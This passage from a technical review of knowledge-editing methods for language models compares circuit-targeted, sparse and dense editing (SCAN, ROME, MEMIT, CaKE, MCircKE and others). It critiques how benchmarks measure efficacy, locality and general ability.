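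For RECT, the SCAN paper lists edits to a single layer and a "sparse rate" of 0.2. If this rate means that RECT kept 20% of each weight change, that is half of what RECT's developers recommend, and they found that edits were weaker at that level. MEMIT's efficacy of zero on Llama3.1-8B is also low if the SCAN team made the 1,000 edits in batches of 100, but it is plausible if they made them one at a time. The paper's settings tables do not list a batch size.

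The settings for the triggered methods look fairer. GRACE's radius, learning rate and number of steps match its defaults. MELO did better in the SCAN paper than in *LadderEdit*, where its efficacy was 66% and its generalisation 59% after 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B. So SCAN's lead over these two methods is harder to dismiss than its lead over the dense ones.

The SCAN benchmarks stop at 3,000 edits, which also limits what they can show about density. Suresh and Hariharan extended AlphaEdit to 10,000 edits and found that performance stayed stable up to 3,000 and degraded after about 5,000, so a dense method with its published settings would not be expected to fail within the SCAN tests. No independent replication of SCAN seems to have appeared by December 2026, and Fang and colleagues did not include SCAN among their baselines.

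## Whether finding a circuit shows where to edit

Circuit-targeted editing assumes that the components that produce a fact are the right ones to change. But an edit can succeed in one place even if the model normally recalls the fact somewhere else, and the first large test of the assumption suggests that this is very common. A successful edit therefore doesn't prove that researchers have located a fact, though they have often treated it as proof.

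### Does tracing predict where an edit works?

Meng and colleagues used causal-tracing results averaged over many facts to choose which layer ROME edits. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Peter Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing also predicts where an individual fact is easiest to edit. For each of 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J knew, they calculated two scores at each of nine layers.

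The first score, the tracing effect, is the share of the probability lost to noise in the subject that comes back after restoring the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers:

$$\frac{p_{restored} - p_{noised}}{p_{clean} - p_{noised}}$$

With the Space Needle prompt, noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring five layers raised it to 0.462, the tracing effect would be 0.5.

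The second is the rewrite score, which compares the rise in the new answer's probability with the largest rise possible:

$$\frac{p_{after} - p_{before}}{1 - p_{before}}$$

If tracing shows where to edit, facts with a high tracing effect at a layer should have high rewrite scores there. At layer 6, ROME's default in GPT-J, the correlation between the two was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. Tracing located many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and MEMIT edit, but both methods could still change those facts.

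Hase and colleagues then measured how much of the variation in rewrite scores each factor explained. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7%, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%, so tracing added almost nothing once the layer was known.

These percentages exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. However, the conclusion was the same when the team scored edits on rephrasings and neighbouring facts, and when it used GPT-2 XL, the zsRE dataset or a different way of locating facts.

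Replacing a fact may be the wrong task for tracing, so the team tried four others: erasing a fact, strengthening it, restoring the answer the model gives when the subject is noisy, and forcing the right answer out of a noisy subject. Tracing explained at most an extra 3.2% of the variation. It helped most with the last task, which has the same set-up as tracing but little practical use.

The proposed explanation is that many layers could store a fact and some happen to do so. Every layer adds to the residual stream, so an edit at one layer can override what several others contribute. Tracing finds where information about the answer is during a run, which is not necessarily where an edit would best change the answer.

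This result concerns whole layers, dense edits and models of up to 6 billion parameters, so it does not directly refute SCAN, which selects individual features. But it means that a high score in SCAN's attribution graph is not enough reason to expect a better edit. Tracing was more useful for choosing the token than for choosing the layer, since ROME works better on average at the subject's last token, where tracing found large MLP effects. SCAN takes its features from the same token.

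### Locating the lookup instead of the answer

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue that the problem is with causal tracing and similar methods, not with locating facts in general. They distinguish two stages of recall. In the lookup stage, MLP layers add information about the subject, such as an athlete's sport, to the subject's vector. In the extraction stage, later components select the attribute needed to answer the prompt and turn it into an answer. Methods that rank components by their effect on the output tend to select extraction components. Editing these can change the answer to one kind of prompt while leaving the old fact available for other kinds.

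To find the lookup layers for sports facts, the team trained simple classifiers to read an athlete's sport from the model's activations and chose the layers where the classifiers' accuracy rose fastest. CounterFact has too many possible answers for this method, so there the team first found the components that write directly to the output, then the MLPs that affect the answer through those components. The team fine-tuned only the chosen layers. For comparison, it also fine-tuned the same number of weights in components chosen by output-based methods or at random. Two other comparisons were fine-tuning all the MLPs and fine-tuning the whole model.

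The tests used Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, with 16 or 64 edits. Models edited in their lookup layers gave an athlete's new sport more often in multiple-choice questions, by more than 40 percentage points. Guo and colleagues also retrained the edited models on the original sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. The retraining recovered up to 63% of the old answers after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after lookup edits.

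These results are good evidence that location affects how thoroughly an edit replaces a fact. Guo and colleagues also confirm the earlier finding about tracing, since edits guided by output-based methods often did no better than updating the whole model. The advantage of editing lookup layers depended on the task. When the edit reassigned every player of one sport to golf, most choices of location performed about equally well.

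By this definition, SCAN's attribution graph is output-based, because it starts from the old answer and works backwards. But SCAN keeps only the features at the subject, which probably brings it closer to the lookup stage. If so, restricting the features to the subject may matter more than using the graph.

*Where Identity Lives* (2026) also reports mixed results from removing people's identities from models that process images and text. Updating the MLP layers that tracing ranked highest removed the information while preserving other abilities, and updating lower-ranked or randomly chosen layers worked less well. Attention layers also had a strong tracing peak, but updating them barely removed anything, so a high tracing score was useful only for the right kind of component.

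Circuits may also move as a model changes. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) criticises locating components once and relying on the result throughout later training. The same concern applies to long sequences of weight edits, since the circuit for a fact may be different after a thousand edits. SCAN largely avoids this problem by leaving the original weights unchanged.

Nobody has an independent record of which weights hold a given fact. *LACUNA* (2026) points out that comparing one locating method with another therefore shows only whether they agree. Editing the located weights is an appealing alternative test, but an edit can succeed even in weights that don't hold the fact.

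### CaKE trains the model to use a new fact

The location of an edit seems to matter more when a question requires several steps. Suppose an edit changes Eddie Mathews's citizenship from the United States to the United Kingdom. When asked for the capital of his country, the model should now answer "London", but it may still answer "Washington D.C." *CaKE* (Yao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) studied how models answer such two-step questions without writing out the steps.

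They found that, roughly, early layers compute the intermediate answer (the country), middle layers carry it to the last token of the prompt, and later layers use it to compute the final answer. To test this, they replaced the intermediate answer inside the model. For a question about the currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, they swapped France for China and checked whether the answer became "Renminbi". Such swaps worked in 85% of cases on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 97% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

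An edit at one depth can therefore miss the point in the computation where the model uses the fact. After ROME edited an early layer of Llama-3-8B, the model answered 16.7% of two-step questions correctly when the edited fact came first, but only 7.8% when it came second. WISE, which edits a late layer, did better when the edited fact came second (67.4%) than when it came first (49.9%). These results suggest that the choice of layer matters more for multi-step questions than for direct ones, which the model can answer after an edit to almost any layer.

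CaKE tries to make the new fact available at every depth:

1. It states the fact in several wordings.
2. A second language model writes short puzzles that require the fact. In some, the fact is needed late: three people wear different colours, and the question asks for the citizenship of the person in green. In others, it is needed early: a book mentions Japan on page 6 and China on page 72, and the question asks which page mentions the person's country.
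3. CaKE fine-tunes the model on this material with LoRA, which trains a low-rank change to each chosen weight matrix. It changes the MLPs in all layers.

Yao and colleagues use their analysis of circuits to design CaKE's training data, but CaKE does not look for the circuit of each fact. They train every layer because they found it difficult to determine which was best. The table gives the percentage of multi-step questions answered correctly on MQuAKE.

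| Method | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 10.1 | 12.6 |
| MEMIT | 11.5 | 11.1 |
| ROME | 17.6 | 10.7 |
| WISE | 24.0 | 9.8 |
| LoRA on the plain fact | 27.6 | 24.9 |
| CaKE | 57.3 | 61.4 |

The gap between the last two rows suggests that most of the gain comes from the training data. But designing that data may not have required circuit analysis, since ordinary multi-step questions about the new fact might have worked as well.

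General ability changed little. On Llama-3-8B, MMLU fell from 63.8% to 63.0% and GSM8K rose from 75.2% to 76.0%. But MEMIT, which causes models in the same family to collapse over long sequences of edits, changed each score by 0.01 points in this test, so the conditions were evidently too mild to reveal collapse. Yao and colleagues don't report results for a long sequence of edits.

### MCircKE updates only the circuit

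Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, come closer to a direct test of circuit-targeted weight editing. Their method, MCircKE, finds a circuit for each multi-step question and restricts the weight changes to it:

1. It joins the original facts into one question, such as who is head of state of the country where Fernando Santos holds citizenship. It then makes a matching question about another person, such as Lionel Messi.
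2. It scores every connection between the model's attention heads and MLPs by how much that connection contributes to the difference between the two answers.
3. It keeps the highest-scoring connections: 4,000 in GPT-2 Large, 10,000 in GPT-2 XL and 5,000 in GPT-J.
4. It trains LoRA changes on the new fact, but only in the components that those connections join.

The score of connection $e$ is

$$\phi(e) \approx (x_e^{clean} - x_e^{corrupt})\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_e}$$

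where $x_e$ is the activation that the connection carries and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. SCAN also multiplies a gradient by an activation, but MCircKE averages the gradient over five points between the two questions. A component that matters a great deal can have a gradient near zero at any single point, and averaging makes it less likely that the method will miss it.

The next table gives accuracy on multi-step questions from a 3,000-case version of MQuAKE.

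| Method | GPT-2 Large | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 24.1 | 25.6 | 9.8 | 31.2 |
| ROME | 15.0 | 12.5 | 23.2 | 39.0 |
| CaKE | 35.0 | 40.5 | 56.3 | 35.4 |
| MCircKE | 50.4 | 49.0 | 59.3 | 46.2 |

MCircKE has the best score on every model, although its lead over CaKE on GPT-J is small. CaKE is better at recalling the edited fact itself on the two GPT-2 models. The Qwen column deserves caution because its ranking of CaKE and ROME differs from that of Yao and colleagues, who measured 63.1% for CaKE and 8.8% for ROME on a similar set of questions with the instruction-tuned version of this model.

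MCircKE also looks for the circuit using the same chain of facts that the test question requires, an advantage that would be hard to reproduce in practice. Someone who updates a person's citizenship cannot know whether users will later ask about the country's capital, currency or head of state.

### Is it the circuit or the restriction?

Zhao and colleagues ran the control that the SCAN paper lacks, comparing the circuit with other parts of GPT-2 Large on 1,000 cases.

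| What the edit can change | Edited fact | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| MCircKE's circuit | 73.2 | 67.7 |
| The whole model | 61.4 | 39.3 |
| All MLPs | 58.9 | 26.0 |
| The same number of random connections | 26.4 | 15.1 |

Training the circuit gave much better results than training random connections, and also better results than training the whole model. This is the strongest evidence here for circuit-targeted editing. However, the random control's low scores are puzzling. GPT-2 Large has only 720 attention heads and 36 MLPs, so 4,000 random connections should reach nearly all of them. If MCircKE trains every component its connections reach, the random version should have scored about as well as the whole-model version, but its scores were less than half as high. The two versions may differ in some way besides the choice of connections.

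In a control experiment outside fact editing, however, training weights chosen from a circuit worked about as well as training random ones. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, fine-tuned models on a task while allowing only 30% of the weights to change, chosen either from a circuit or at random. Across 16 combinations of selection method and model, the average accuracy of the two approaches differed by 0.1 percentage points.

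Freezing 70% of the model limited the damage from training, and it made little difference which 70% the researchers froze. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, perplexity on ordinary text was 11.05 before training. It rose to between 11.7 and 14.1 after training with either kind of selection, and to between 14.2 and 22.0 after training all the weights. If fact editing works the same way, a sparse edit could preserve general ability without using a circuit to choose the weights.

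Seth and colleagues also found that a circuit can explain a model's behaviour well and still be a poor guide to changing the model. They pruned the same Llama model according to ten rankings of its components. Rankings whose circuits better reproduced the model's original behaviour tended to leave the pruned model less accurate (rank correlation −0.78). This result comes from one model and one task, and other tasks gave different correlations.

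MCircKE's tests provide little evidence about collapse. MCircKE changed MMLU scores by 0.10% and CommonsenseQA scores by 0.24%, but ROME's changes were also small, at 0.06% and 0.41%. All the tests used single edits, and Zhao and colleagues leave open whether the method could support thousands of edits.

There is reason to expect successive edits to interfere with each other, because the circuits for 200 different cases overlapped far more than random sets of the same size. Zhao and colleagues see this overlap as a chance to reuse circuits and save computation, but it also means that successive edits would keep changing the same components. MCircKE's edits also aren't sparse within those components, since LoRA generally changes every entry of the matrices it trains. Restricting edits to a circuit could therefore concentrate the damage instead of preventing it.

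### One mask that reverses most edits

In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) started from a finished edit and looked for the part that makes it work. They trained a mask of ones and zeros that switches off selected entries of the edited weight matrix. The training rewarded a mask for making the old answer more probable than the new one, switching off no more than about 10% of the entries, and keeping the model's outputs close to the original.

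For ROME, the team trained one mask on 3,000 separate edits, each with its own edited matrix, and tested it on 1,700 others. For MEMIT, the team used batches of 1,000 facts and masked only one of the edited layers. An edit counts as reversed if the old answer becomes more probable than the new one. The last column shows results for a stricter test, in which the model's top answer must match the unedited model's.

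| Method | Model | Entries switched off | Unseen edits reversed | Original top answer restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

The mask was not trained on the facts in the test edits, so it cannot have memorised their old answers. It also reversed 77% of ROME edits on GPT-2 XL and 59% on Llama-3.2-3B for types of relation that were not in its training data. The old facts must therefore still be recoverable from the edited model.

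The researchers then kept the mask in place while ROME made new edits. ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%, so most edits depend on the entries that the mask removes.

Holmov and colleagues conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress retrieval of a fact but leave it stored. In their account, the edited layer writes an unusually strong signal into the residual stream. In GPT-2 XL, ROME made that layer's contribution to the answer 35 times larger. Attention in later layers focuses on this signal and suppresses the old fact, while later MLPs process the old and new facts in much the same way. Applying the mask removes the excess attention.

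The evidence that the old fact survives is stronger than the evidence for this explanation. Weakening the signal at its source would reduce its effects everywhere downstream, so the drop in attention does not prove that the edit works through attention. The blocking test also leaves the cause uncertain. A random mask of the same size would show how much of ROME's drop in success came from losing these particular entries and how much came from damage to the layer ROME edits.

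Holmov and colleagues tested only ROME and MEMIT, leaving AlphaEdit and methods such as MEND to future work. The mask would have nothing to reverse in SCAN, where the old facts remain stored by design. CaKE and MCircKE change more of the path that a fact takes through the model, but their tests measure only whether the model can use the new fact. The retraining and classifier tests that Guo and colleagues used would help settle whether the old one is gone.

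The mask gives mixed support for sparse editing. Switching off fewer than 10% of the entries in a matrix can undo a dense edit, which seems to support the claim that only a few entries matter. However, this doesn't show that the edit would work with those entries alone. Removing whole neurons was a poor way to reverse edits, since the researchers had to remove 90% to 100% of them to undo nine edits in ten.

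The larger problem is that the same entries matter for thousands of facts. The case for sparse editing assumes that each fact has its own small set of weights, so that edits to different facts don't overlap. If ROME and MEMIT could change only the entries that the mask identifies, every edit would fall in the same small part of the matrix.

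## What editing and benchmark scores fail to show

ROME and MEMIT edits can score close to 100% on efficacy while the old fact remains recoverable from the weights, so a high score doesn't show that the old fact is gone. This matters to both sides of the argument about density, because supporters of sparse editing point to SCAN's flat benchmark curves, and the case for dense editing relies on the scores that methods such as REVIVE and UltraEdit maintain over long sequences of edits.

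### Testing an edit with its negation

*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether edited models distinguish a fact from its negation. The researchers made 2,000 edits, in batches of 100, to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with nine locate-then-edit methods. After an edit that changes Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue to English, the model should continue "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", but not "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not". They also made every edit in a negated form, with "is not" in the prompt and the same target.

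The table shows how often Llama gave the edit's target after MEMIT edits, under an exact-match rule.

| Dataset | Edit "is", test "is" | Edit "is", test "is not" | Edit "is not", test "is not" | Edit "is not", test "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 97.8 | 81.5 |
| zsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 94.8 | 83.5 |
| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 95.6 | 79.0 |
| WikiCounterfact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 73.7 | 43.6 |

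Liu and colleagues conclude that editing creates a shortcut from the subject to the new object that depends little on the words in between. They compare this to adversarial attacks, such as a small, meaningless change to a picture of a panda that makes a classifier label it a gibbon.

The result is unsurprising because these methods take the key at the subject's last token, before the model has read "is" or "not", and the search for a target value mainly rewards a higher probability for "English". Neither step treats the prompt as a claim that could be true or false. Later layers could still use "not" to change the answer, but they often fail to do so.

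The evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. It describes all nine methods as collapsing on all four datasets, but on WikiCounterfact, Llama gave the target after "is not" only 4% to 8% of the time. The paper also reports no scores for the unedited models. If an unedited model often continues "is not" with "French", the edited model has the same weakness with negation as any other model, and it handles the new fact much as it handles old ones.

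In a second test, the model had to judge whether a statement such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" was true. The score leaves out statements that the model called true both before and after editing. On CounterFact, Llama edited with MEMIT scored 64.6% on this test and 98.2% on efficacy. Qwen scored 37.3% and 93.4%. Many edits therefore change what the model writes after a prompt without changing its judgement of the same fact.

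However, the right answer in this test is always "true", so a damaged model that calls everything true would score 100%. This may have happened with EMMET on MQuAKE. After EMMET's edits, Qwen scored 74.1% on the true-or-false test, compared with 12% to 17% for the other eight methods, even though EMMET's edits had an efficacy of only 38.2%. Adding false statements to the test would show whether it did.

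RECT drops entries from the weight change, but this didn't help with negation. Llama still gave the target after "is not" in 69.2% of CounterFact tests, almost the same as with MEMIT. SCAN would probably have the same problem, because it also takes its features from the subject's last token.

### Letting the model finish its own answer

Many editing tests use teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct preceding tokens at each step of its answer. Suppose the target is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" and the model's first word would be "Stanford". The test marks that word wrong, then replaces it with "Massachusetts" before the model predicts the next word. Almost any model can then predict "Institute of Technology". If each word is one token, the model scores 75% for an answer it would not have produced on its own.

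Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much this and other habits inflate the scores. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three standard question-answering datasets, and used editing to correct models' wrong answers. With single edits to Llama-2-7B-Chat, six methods averaged 38.5% under realistic conditions, whereas the usual scoring gives about 96%. Scores also dropped on existing benchmarks, so the new questions were not the main reason. Across three models, average efficacy fell from 95.6% to 43.8% on zsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact.

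Realistic conditions differ from the usual ones in four ways. The next table shows the effect of adding these differences one at a time, for single edits to Llama-3-8B on 3,000 QAEdit questions.

| Scoring | MEMIT | ROME (corrected) | Fine-tuning | WISE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual scoring | 96.5 | 98.5 | 100 | 90.8 | 99.8 |
| Task instructions added to the prompt | 90.7 | 93.0 | 93.7 | 83.8 | 41.2 |
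| Model generates every token itself | 78.6 | 85.1 | 80.0 | 59.2 | 3.6 |
| Another model judges the answer | 70.4 | 78.3 | 75.1 | 48.2 | 0.3 |
| Model decides when to stop | 52.9 | 55.6 | 52.8 | 10.8 | 0.0 |

Removing teacher forcing lowers MEMIT's score by 12 points when the prompt includes instructions and by less than 4 when it doesn't. MEMIT loses the most at the last step, which stops cutting the output to the length of the target. The usual scoring makes that cut, which hides anything the model writes after it. Some edited models repeated the answer over and over, and others added something false. One model, asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, gave the target, "April 1st", and then continued "ends at noon on April 2nd".

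Part of this last drop may occur because the model fails to stop generating text, rather than because it fails to learn the fact. Letting the fine-tuned model decide when to stop lowered its score by 80 points without instructions and by 22 points with them. Running the unedited model on questions it already answers correctly would show how much of the problem comes from editing.

Yang and colleagues then made 1,000 edits to each of three models, one at a time. Under realistic scoring, ROME and MEMIT got at most 0.2% of the edited questions right, GRACE about 2%, and WISE 6% to 20%. Fine-tuning did best, at 23% to 53%, but its locality was only 0.4% to 20%. The experiment did not include AlphaEdit or the more durable dense methods.

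Dense weight changes alone cannot explain these results, since GRACE and WISE leave the original weights intact and still lost the most in the single-edit test. The results also matter for SCAN, whose perfect efficacy shows that the new object is the model's top answer but not whether the model goes on to write something sensible.

### What locality scores count

Many locality tests compare the edited model's answer with a reference answer instead of with its answer before editing. For example, zsRE includes a question about who played Desmond Doss's father in the film *Hacksaw Ridge*, with Hugo Weaving as the reference answer. If the model's answer was already wrong before editing, a wrong answer afterward isn't evidence that editing caused damage.

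Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, tested unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 2,000 of these questions. The model's own answers agreed with the reference about 33% of the time. The usual token-by-token score was 40.6% on the questions the model got right and 37.6% on those it got wrong, so the score is a very poor measure of what the model knows.

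The team instead checks whether the model's most likely first token after a question is the same before and after editing. The table shows results for 2,000 edits made in one batch.

| Dataset | Version | Efficacy | Usual locality score | First token unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | Unedited | 7.6 | 89.3 | 100 |
| | WISE | 18.0 | 83.4 | 97.7 |
| | MEMIT | 97.4 | 87.7 | 76.8 |
| | AlphaEdit | 95.6 | 87.2 | 71.2 |
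| zsRE | Unedited | 38.1 | 38.6 | 100 |
| | MEMIT | 92.3 | 43.3 | 46.0 |
| | AlphaEdit | 90.8 | 45.3 | 32.6 |
| | AdaEdit | 92.7 | 48.0 | 13.8 |

Among the zsRE methods in the table, those that change the model's behaviour more get higher scores on the usual measure. AdaEdit, a locate-then-edit variant, has the best locality score even though it changed the first token on 86% of the questions.

The usual score also barely changes when a method does more to preserve the model's existing behavior. When Liu and colleagues raised the weight on MEMIT's preservation term from 150 to 1.5 million, the usual score on CounterFact rose from 87.1 to 89.7, while the share of unchanged first tokens rose from 74.1% to 95.4%. A method can therefore change a model considerably and still appear to have almost no side effects.

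First-token agreement has the opposite weakness, because it counts harmless changes as damage. An answer that began with "The actor" before editing and begins with "Hugo" afterward may still state the same fact. Something like this probably happened on zsRE, where exact matches with the reference answers rose from 0.2% to 5.1% after MEMIT edits. The edits seem to have made the model answer in the dataset's short format. MEMIT's 46% agreement therefore doesn't mean it damaged over half of the unrelated facts. SCAN's locality test already compares the edited model with the unedited one, so it avoids the problem with reference answers.

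Self-comparison doesn't solve a separate problem with failed edits. Zhang and colleagues point out that an edit that does nothing can get a high locality score because it leaves neighbouring facts alone. In the table, for example, WISE leaves 97.7% of first tokens unchanged but has only 18% efficacy.

A method can score higher on locality, which CounterFact measures on neighbouring facts, because some of its edits fail. Unedited Llama-3-8B scores 89.7. Suppose that each successful edit lowers the score on its own neighbours to 62, about what MEMIT with REVIVE reaches after 10,000 edits, and doesn't affect the neighbours of other edits. If every edit works, locality is 62. If half of them do nothing, it is about 76, which is 14 points higher. Locality scores are therefore informative only when the methods being compared have similar efficacy and generalisation.

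Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the criticism of existing tests but did not run REVIVE on newer tests. The locality scores from other long runs of dense edits need the same caution.

### What the general-ability benchmarks detect

GLUE tasks ask for a short label, such as whether two sentences mean the same thing. Papers on editing often report F1, which combines precision (how many of the model's "yes" answers are right) with recall (how many of the true cases it finds). If two thirds of the sentence pairs are paraphrases, a model that always says "yes" has a precision of 2/3 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is

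$$\frac{2 \times \tfrac23 \times 1}{\tfrac23 + 1} = 0.8$$

A model that always outputs "no" gets an F1 score of zero, and so does one that outputs neither word. Some versions average F1 over both labels, which reduces this problem. A fall to zero on GLUE is a clear sign of serious damage, but it doesn't show whether the model has lost its understanding of language or just stopped answering in the required format.

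MMLU can detect a broad loss of knowledge, but evaluators often score it by comparing the probabilities of the letters A to D, which requires no writing from the model. A model can therefore pick the right letter even if it can no longer write a coherent paragraph.

GSM8K requires the model to write out a solution, and one mistake can spoil the result. Suppose editing gives the model a 0.5% chance of a fatal mistake at each token. It would avoid such a mistake in 99.5% of one-token answers, but in only about 61% of 100-token solutions ($0.995^{100}$). The NMKE results fit this pattern, since the GSM8K score fell four times as far as the MMLU score between 3,000 and 5,000 edits. Answer length may not be the whole explanation, because arithmetic may be more fragile than factual recall.

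GSM8K normally checks only the final number, so its scores are weak evidence of how well a model writes longer text. Tests like this can miss damage such as repetitive text, which ENCORE's norm penalty alone did not eliminate.

The evidence for both dense and sparse edits is limited because most of it comes from benchmarks that need only a choice or a label. Five of SCAN's six benchmarks are multiple-choice, and only GSM8K needs a longer answer. The results for REVIVE at 10,000 edits and UltraEdit at 30,000 come from GLUE, which needs only labels. SPHERE's results at 15,000 edits are stronger evidence on longer answers because they include GSM8K.

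An average score can hide the loss of a whole ability. If a model starts with equal scores on seven tasks and falls to zero on one, it keeps 85.7% of its average performance. That is close to the 86.3% reported for REVIVE, but a single failed task probably doesn't explain that figure, because Zhang and colleagues found consistent trends across their tasks. An average would also have partly hidden the decline in paraphrase recognition with Norm-Anchor Scaling.

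Small test sets add to the uncertainty. A model with a true accuracy of 60% could easily score anywhere from 50% to 70% on 100 questions, because the standard error is about 5 points. Using the same questions before and after editing reduces this noise but doesn't remove it.

### Half a million real changes

CounterFact's false facts and zsRE's simple questions poorly represent the updates a deployed model would need. *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) introduces WikiBigEdit, a benchmark of 506,035 question-answer pairs built from changes to Wikidata over eight consecutive periods between February and July 2024. Besides the edited questions, it includes rephrasings, versions in the voice of characters such as a pirate or a detective, questions that combine two edited facts, and locality questions.

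On Llama-2-7B, accuracy with the standard weight-changing methods (ROME, its corrected version and MEMIT) fell to nearly zero within about 250 updates. WISE matched the accuracy of retrieval for fewer than 500 updates, then declined to the unedited model's level within 10,000.

Thede and colleagues compared these methods with two simpler approaches. Retrieval stores every question with its answer and adds the two most similar stored pairs to the prompt. Continued fine-tuning trains a low-rank LoRA change on each period in turn. A variant merges the weights after each period, keeping three quarters of the old weights and one quarter of the newly trained ones. The table gives average accuracy over all eight periods on Llama-3-8B.

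| Approach | Edited questions | Rephrased | In character | Two-step | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 46.9 | 44.3 | 40.1 | 44.3 | 46.9 |
| Retrieval | 99.2 | 86.2 | 74.6 | 49.7 | 56.3 |
| LoRA | 62.8 | 56.3 | 46.7 | 43.2 | 46.0 |
| LoRA with merging | 64.8 | 59.8 | 55.7 | 47.7 | 58.2 |

Retrieval is far ahead on everything except two-step questions and locality, but it roughly doubles the time per query. Its near-perfect score on edited questions comes from lookup, like GRACE's, because the test question is already in the store. Accuracy on older rephrased questions fell as the store filled up, much as false matches become more common when a store of edits grows. On two-step questions, retrieval found both necessary facts only 10% of the time.

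Ordinary fine-tuning worked well for about the first 100,000 updates and then declined, while merging kept performance stable. Since LoRA's changes are dense, this is another case where dense changes lasted. But fine-tuning had an easier task in one respect, because it trained on tens of thousands of facts together in each of eight rounds, whereas the editing methods went through them in thousands of steps. The five scores also don't measure general ability.

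The five unedited models average 41% to 50% accuracy on the edited questions, yet the same paper lists 82% of those questions as unsolved. Partial credit for individual tokens could explain the difference. If it does, the gains in the table are hard to interpret as whole facts learned.

The paper's conclusion that editing methods are unsuitable at this scale applies only to ROME, MEMIT and WISE. Later methods keep working through many more edits on the same data. But StableEdit's efficacy was 69.2% after about 500,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B, far below the 95% to 99% that retrieval reached on other models of similar size.

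### Which models researchers have tested

Most of this evidence comes from models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues tested REVIVE on models of 1.5, 6 and 8 billion, the SCAN experiments used models of 2 to 8 billion, and all five models in the WikiBigEdit study have 7 or 8 billion. Several are also old. Liu and colleagues say researchers typically avoid the newest models because the training data for those models may include the test sets.

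It isn't clear how collapse changes with model size. Hu and colleagues found weaker key overlaps in larger models, which should reduce interference, but their largest model had only 13 billion parameters and they did not test for collapse.

Many newer models also have a different structure. In a mixture-of-experts model, each MLP layer is a set of smaller MLPs called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The layer's output is a weighted sum

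$$m = \sum_{n \in S} g_n\,E_n(h)$$

where $S$ is the set of chosen experts, $E_n(h)$ is the output of expert $n$ and $g_n$ is the weight that the router gives it. An edit to one layer changes the input to later routers, which may then choose different experts. This kind of damage can't occur in the models used for most editing research.

*MoEEdit* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) adapts AlphaEdit's projection to mixture-of-experts models. It computes a separate projection for each expert, so that edits barely change that expert's output for a sample of existing knowledge. It then solves for one expert's weight change at a time, because solving for all of them together would take too much computation.

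MoEEdit was tested with 1,000 edits in batches of 50 on Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of its 128 experts per token, and GPT-OSS-20B, which uses 4 of 32. On CounterFact, it reached 99.3% efficacy, 94.1% generalisation and 81.0% locality with Qwen3. Efficacy (95.9%) and locality (81.1%) were similar with GPT-OSS, but generalisation was only 44.1%, lower than plain fine-tuning's 58.4%. MoEEdit still had the best overall score on GPT-OSS because that score is a simple average of the three metrics.

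To measure changes in routing, Gu and colleagues calculated the Jaccard overlap between the experts chosen before and after editing. On Qwen3, the overlap was 87% to 90% with MoEEdit, so on average about half an expert out of eight changed. With plain fine-tuning, it was 24% to 30%, so more than half of the experts changed. Removing the projection lowered MoEEdit's overlap to about 73%, so the projection accounts for part of the stability.

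These results show that dense changes within experts can leave routing largely intact over 20 batches. They don't show whether a mixture-of-experts model would collapse over a longer sequence. The tests also included no general-ability benchmark, so we don't know whether the model kept its general ability over these 20 batches. The comparison left out MEMIT and AlphaEdit, the methods whose collapse on ordinary models prompted the argument that dense changes cause collapse.
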